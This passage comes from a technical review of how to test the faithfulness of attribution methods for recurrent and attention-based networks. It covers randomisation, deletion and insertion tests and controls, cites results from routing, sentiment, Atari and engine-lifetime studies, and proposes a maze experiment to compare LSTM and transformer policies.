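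In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied a version of this test to policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing the next customer at each step. Afifi altered the inputs of the customer with the largest gradient and recorded how often the choice changed, first with trained weights and then with random ones. The policies used three types of encoder to process the problem description, one based on attention and two on graph networks.

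| Encoder | Choices changed: trained | Choices changed: random | Drop in log-probability: trained | Drop in log-probability: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 49% | 12% | 7.65 | -0.32 |
| Graph with expert layers | 47% | 14% | 7.28 | -0.40 |

The trained rate is 1.7 times the random rate for the attention encoder and about 4 times for the graph encoders. Afifi concludes that the attention encoder's attributions partly reflect its architecture. Another explanation, suggested by the log-probabilities, is that an untrained policy has almost no preference between customers, so a negligible change in its scores can alter the choice. The 27% may therefore reflect how close the untrained policy's choices were and be only weak evidence about the attribution. Comparing the trained and random heatmaps directly would avoid this problem.

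Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that an attribution method is faithful. Signal-take-all would pass on most networks because the weights affect its scores, even though it gives no credit to an observation that only opens a gate.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked inputs and measures how much the output changes. An insertion test adds those inputs to an uninformative sequence and measures how much of the original output returns. The two tests detect different errors. In the cue example, signal-take-all ranks the content first and gives the marker no credit. It passes the deletion test perfectly because removing the content eliminates the output, but it fails the insertion test because the content can't get through the gate without the marker. With two readings of the same sign, a method that finds only one of them fails the deletion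 test and passes the insertion test.

Most published comparisons rely on deletion. In the sentiment test by Arras and colleagues, a bidirectional LSTM sorted film-review sentences into five classes. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the change in accuracy. Writing $\Delta$ for that change, they put every method on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}.$$

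The test removes the words that most support the correct class from sentences the LSTM classified correctly, and the words that most oppose it from sentences the LSTM misclassified. Random removal scores 0, and removal guided by occlusion scores 100. This version of occlusion measures the change in the correct class's probability.

| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|
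| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient size | 35 | -18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | -1 | -1 |
| LRP, half | -3 | 3 |

Signal-take-all does almost as well as occlusion on supporting words, with far less computation. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it ranks words by nearly the same operation the test uses. The half rule does no better than chance when it applies to every gate. Arras and colleagues didn't try limiting it to the input gates, so that version could still do better.

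Some methods do well in one of the two experiments by Arras and colleagues and poorly in the other. Contextual decomposition fails on subtraction but scores 92 on word deletion, while gradient times input is nearly perfect on subtraction but scores 66 on word deletion. A researcher who ran only one experiment would choose a method based on which one it was. Poerner and colleagues object that deleting words leaves broken sentences, which may themselves affect the model's output.

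### Controls for a deletion test

Random rankings are an essential control. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) reports an insertion test on 1,000 states from each game, in which random heatmaps beat every saliency method on Frostbite and Space Invaders. The results also depended on the colour used to cover parts of the screen. One method did very well with black and very badly with random colours.

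Every method must also remove the same amount. In a soft deletion test, a method's score for a word sets the probability of keeping or removing it. Suppose two methods rank three words identically, but one scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In a test that keeps high-scoring words, the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second keeps 0.6, so the first will probably look more faithful. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

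$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

They then vary $\pi$ and compare the methods at each level.

Researchers also run the removal test in two ways, once letting the transformer recompute its attention weights after the removal and once holding the weights at their original values. The difference between the results shows how much of the effect comes from redirected attention. Researchers can do the same with a recurrent policy by holding its gates at their recorded values. If removing an observation affects the policy's action only when the gates are free to change, the observation acts through the gates.

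Both controls would have helped in the engine-lifetime study by Nguyen and colleagues. Deleting the top readings moved the predicted lifetime by about 35 cycles when they were ranked by integrated gradients or occlusion, but by only 13 when they were ranked by attention. Attention again did worst in the insertion test, where restoring just the top readings brought the prediction to within 12 cycles of the original with integrated gradients, 11 with occlusion and 39 with attention.

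However, the integrated gradients and occlusion scores come from an LSTM and the attention scores from a transformer, and the transformer may react less to missing readings. Suppose that deleting random readings shifts the LSTM's output by 20 cycles and the transformer's by 5, and that deleting the best possible choice of readings shifts them by 40 and 15. On a scale where random deletion is 0% and the best possible choice is 100%, integrated gradients would score 79% and attention 76%. These four shifts are invented, but the study reports nothing that rules them out.

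Attention is also at a disadvantage in this test because it scores whole time steps rather than individual sensor readings. All the readings at one step share a score, so deleting the top 20% removes about six complete steps out of 30. The other methods can pick individual readings from anywhere in the window.

### Noise, seeds and disagreement

Stability under slight noise, which Nguyen and colleagues measured, is not evidence of faithfulness. A heatmap that always highlighted the last five steps would be perfectly stable, and in their tests attention was as stable as the methods that beat it on deletion.

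Rankings from a second LSTM trained with a different seed agreed less well. Similarly, Afifi found that routing policies across four seeds had the same top-ranked customer in about half of the comparisons.

When networks trained from different seeds produce different heatmaps, the networks may rely on different inputs, or the method may be noisy. To tell which, a researcher can delete the inputs that network A's heatmap ranks highest from both networks, then do the same with network B's heatmap. If each network is affected most by the deletions based on its own heatmap, the networks rely on different inputs. If both sets of deletions affect each network equally, the difference between the heatmaps probably doesn't matter.

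Methods can also pass the same test yet attribute the same network's choices to different inputs. Afifi compared gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference. The rates at which the three methods changed the policy's choice, averaged over the policies, differed by at most 2 percentage points. But for the attention encoder, gradients assigned about 60% of the attribution to vehicle capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share to time windows, at more than 40%.

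Afifi takes this to mean that equally faithful attributions can support different accounts of a decision. But the test altered whole customers, including their demands and time windows together, so it could show that the methods found equally influential customers but not which features mattered. A test that removes whole time steps from a policy's history has the same limit. To settle a disagreement about which part of an observation mattered, a test has to change those parts separately.

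### Actions and return

The last test is the rollout comparison described earlier, except that the researcher removes a randomly chosen observation in a matched episode as well as removing the top-ranked one. The random removal is necessary because almost any disturbance can change an action when two options are close. In Afifi's policies, the chosen customer's logit was only about 2 higher than the best alternative's on average.

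Another option is to change only the order of the observations, which keeps each one realistic. Wang and colleagues shuffled the first few observations of recorded episodes and found that this changed their agents' later action values, both with a linear recurrent memory and with a transformer. Since the later frames stayed the same, the effect must have come through memory. Shuffling works on any architecture, but it can't show which shuffled observation was responsible.

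### A fair comparison of recurrence and attention

No study appears to have compared attribution through a recurrent policy with attention weights in an attention policy that performs equally well. The closest study of trained policies is by Wang and colleagues, who trained seven kinds of memory, including a GRU and a transformer, on the same games. However, they used only one gradient measure and didn't evaluate attention weights. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) compares many methods on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, using synthetic data in which the important features are known, but the networks are classifiers.

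*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers with the same data and settings. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks didn't reliably hold for transformers, so comparisons of methods need to control for architecture. Attention rollout gave stable heatmaps, but they located objects poorly.

A small maze would be enough to run the missing comparison:

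1. **Make two observations matter jointly.** The agent sees a light early in the corridor and a sign later. If the light is green, the sign points to the goal, and if it is red, the sign points the wrong way. Every other corridor step shows an irrelevant arrow. The positions of the light and the sign vary between episodes, so a method can't succeed by always highlighting the same steps.
2. **Train matched policies.** Use an LSTM or GRU and a transformer whose context covers the whole episode, with the same image encoder and at least ten seeds each. Match their returns on the maze and on a version where the light and sign stay visible. Return on the maze alone isn't enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two memories had average returns of 0.469 and 0.471, but one lost 0.09 less than the other when the games hid information.
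3. **Explain the same decision.** Replay the same recorded episodes to both policies, and use the logit difference between the two turns at the junction.
4. **Remove information without creating strange inputs.** Redraw the light's colour, the sign's direction or an arrow at random, and average the output over many draws. Every altered sequence is one that could have occurred in training.
5. **Run the shared methods on both policies.** These include gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation, along with random rankings and a ranking by recency. On the transformer, also score raw attention weights and attention times gradient.
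6. **Score by insertion.** Keep each method's top two observations, redraw all the others and measure how much of the logit difference remains. Set 0 at the result for two random observations and 100 at the result for the light and the sign, separately for each policy.

A method that finds only the sign would do well on deletion here, because redrawing the sign removes the preference for either turn. It would score about 0 on insertion, because the sign doesn't indicate which way to turn without the light. The maze is therefore a direct test of signal-take-all and of methods that hold attention weights fixed.

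Integrated gradients gives the light all the credit if the reference differs from the recording only in the light, so averaging over references from other episodes is better. With this averaging, if the output is the product of the light and the sign, each coded as 1 or -1, both integrated gradients and Shapley values give half the credit to the light and half to the sign.

Occlusion should work almost perfectly because neither observation is redundant. A second maze could show the sign three times, with one copy sometimes wrong, so that the agent has to follow the majority. When all three copies agree, reversing one leaves the majority unchanged, so single-step occlusion may miss all three.

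The transformer allows the fairest comparison between attention weights and attribution methods, because both explain the same network. For methods that run on both policies, the difference in scores then shows how much harder the recurrent policy is to explain. If relevance propagation scores 90 on the transformer and 50 on the LSTM, recurrence is the likely cause of the lower score. If it scores 50 on both, the problem is more likely its rule for products, which applies to both LSTM gates and attention weights.
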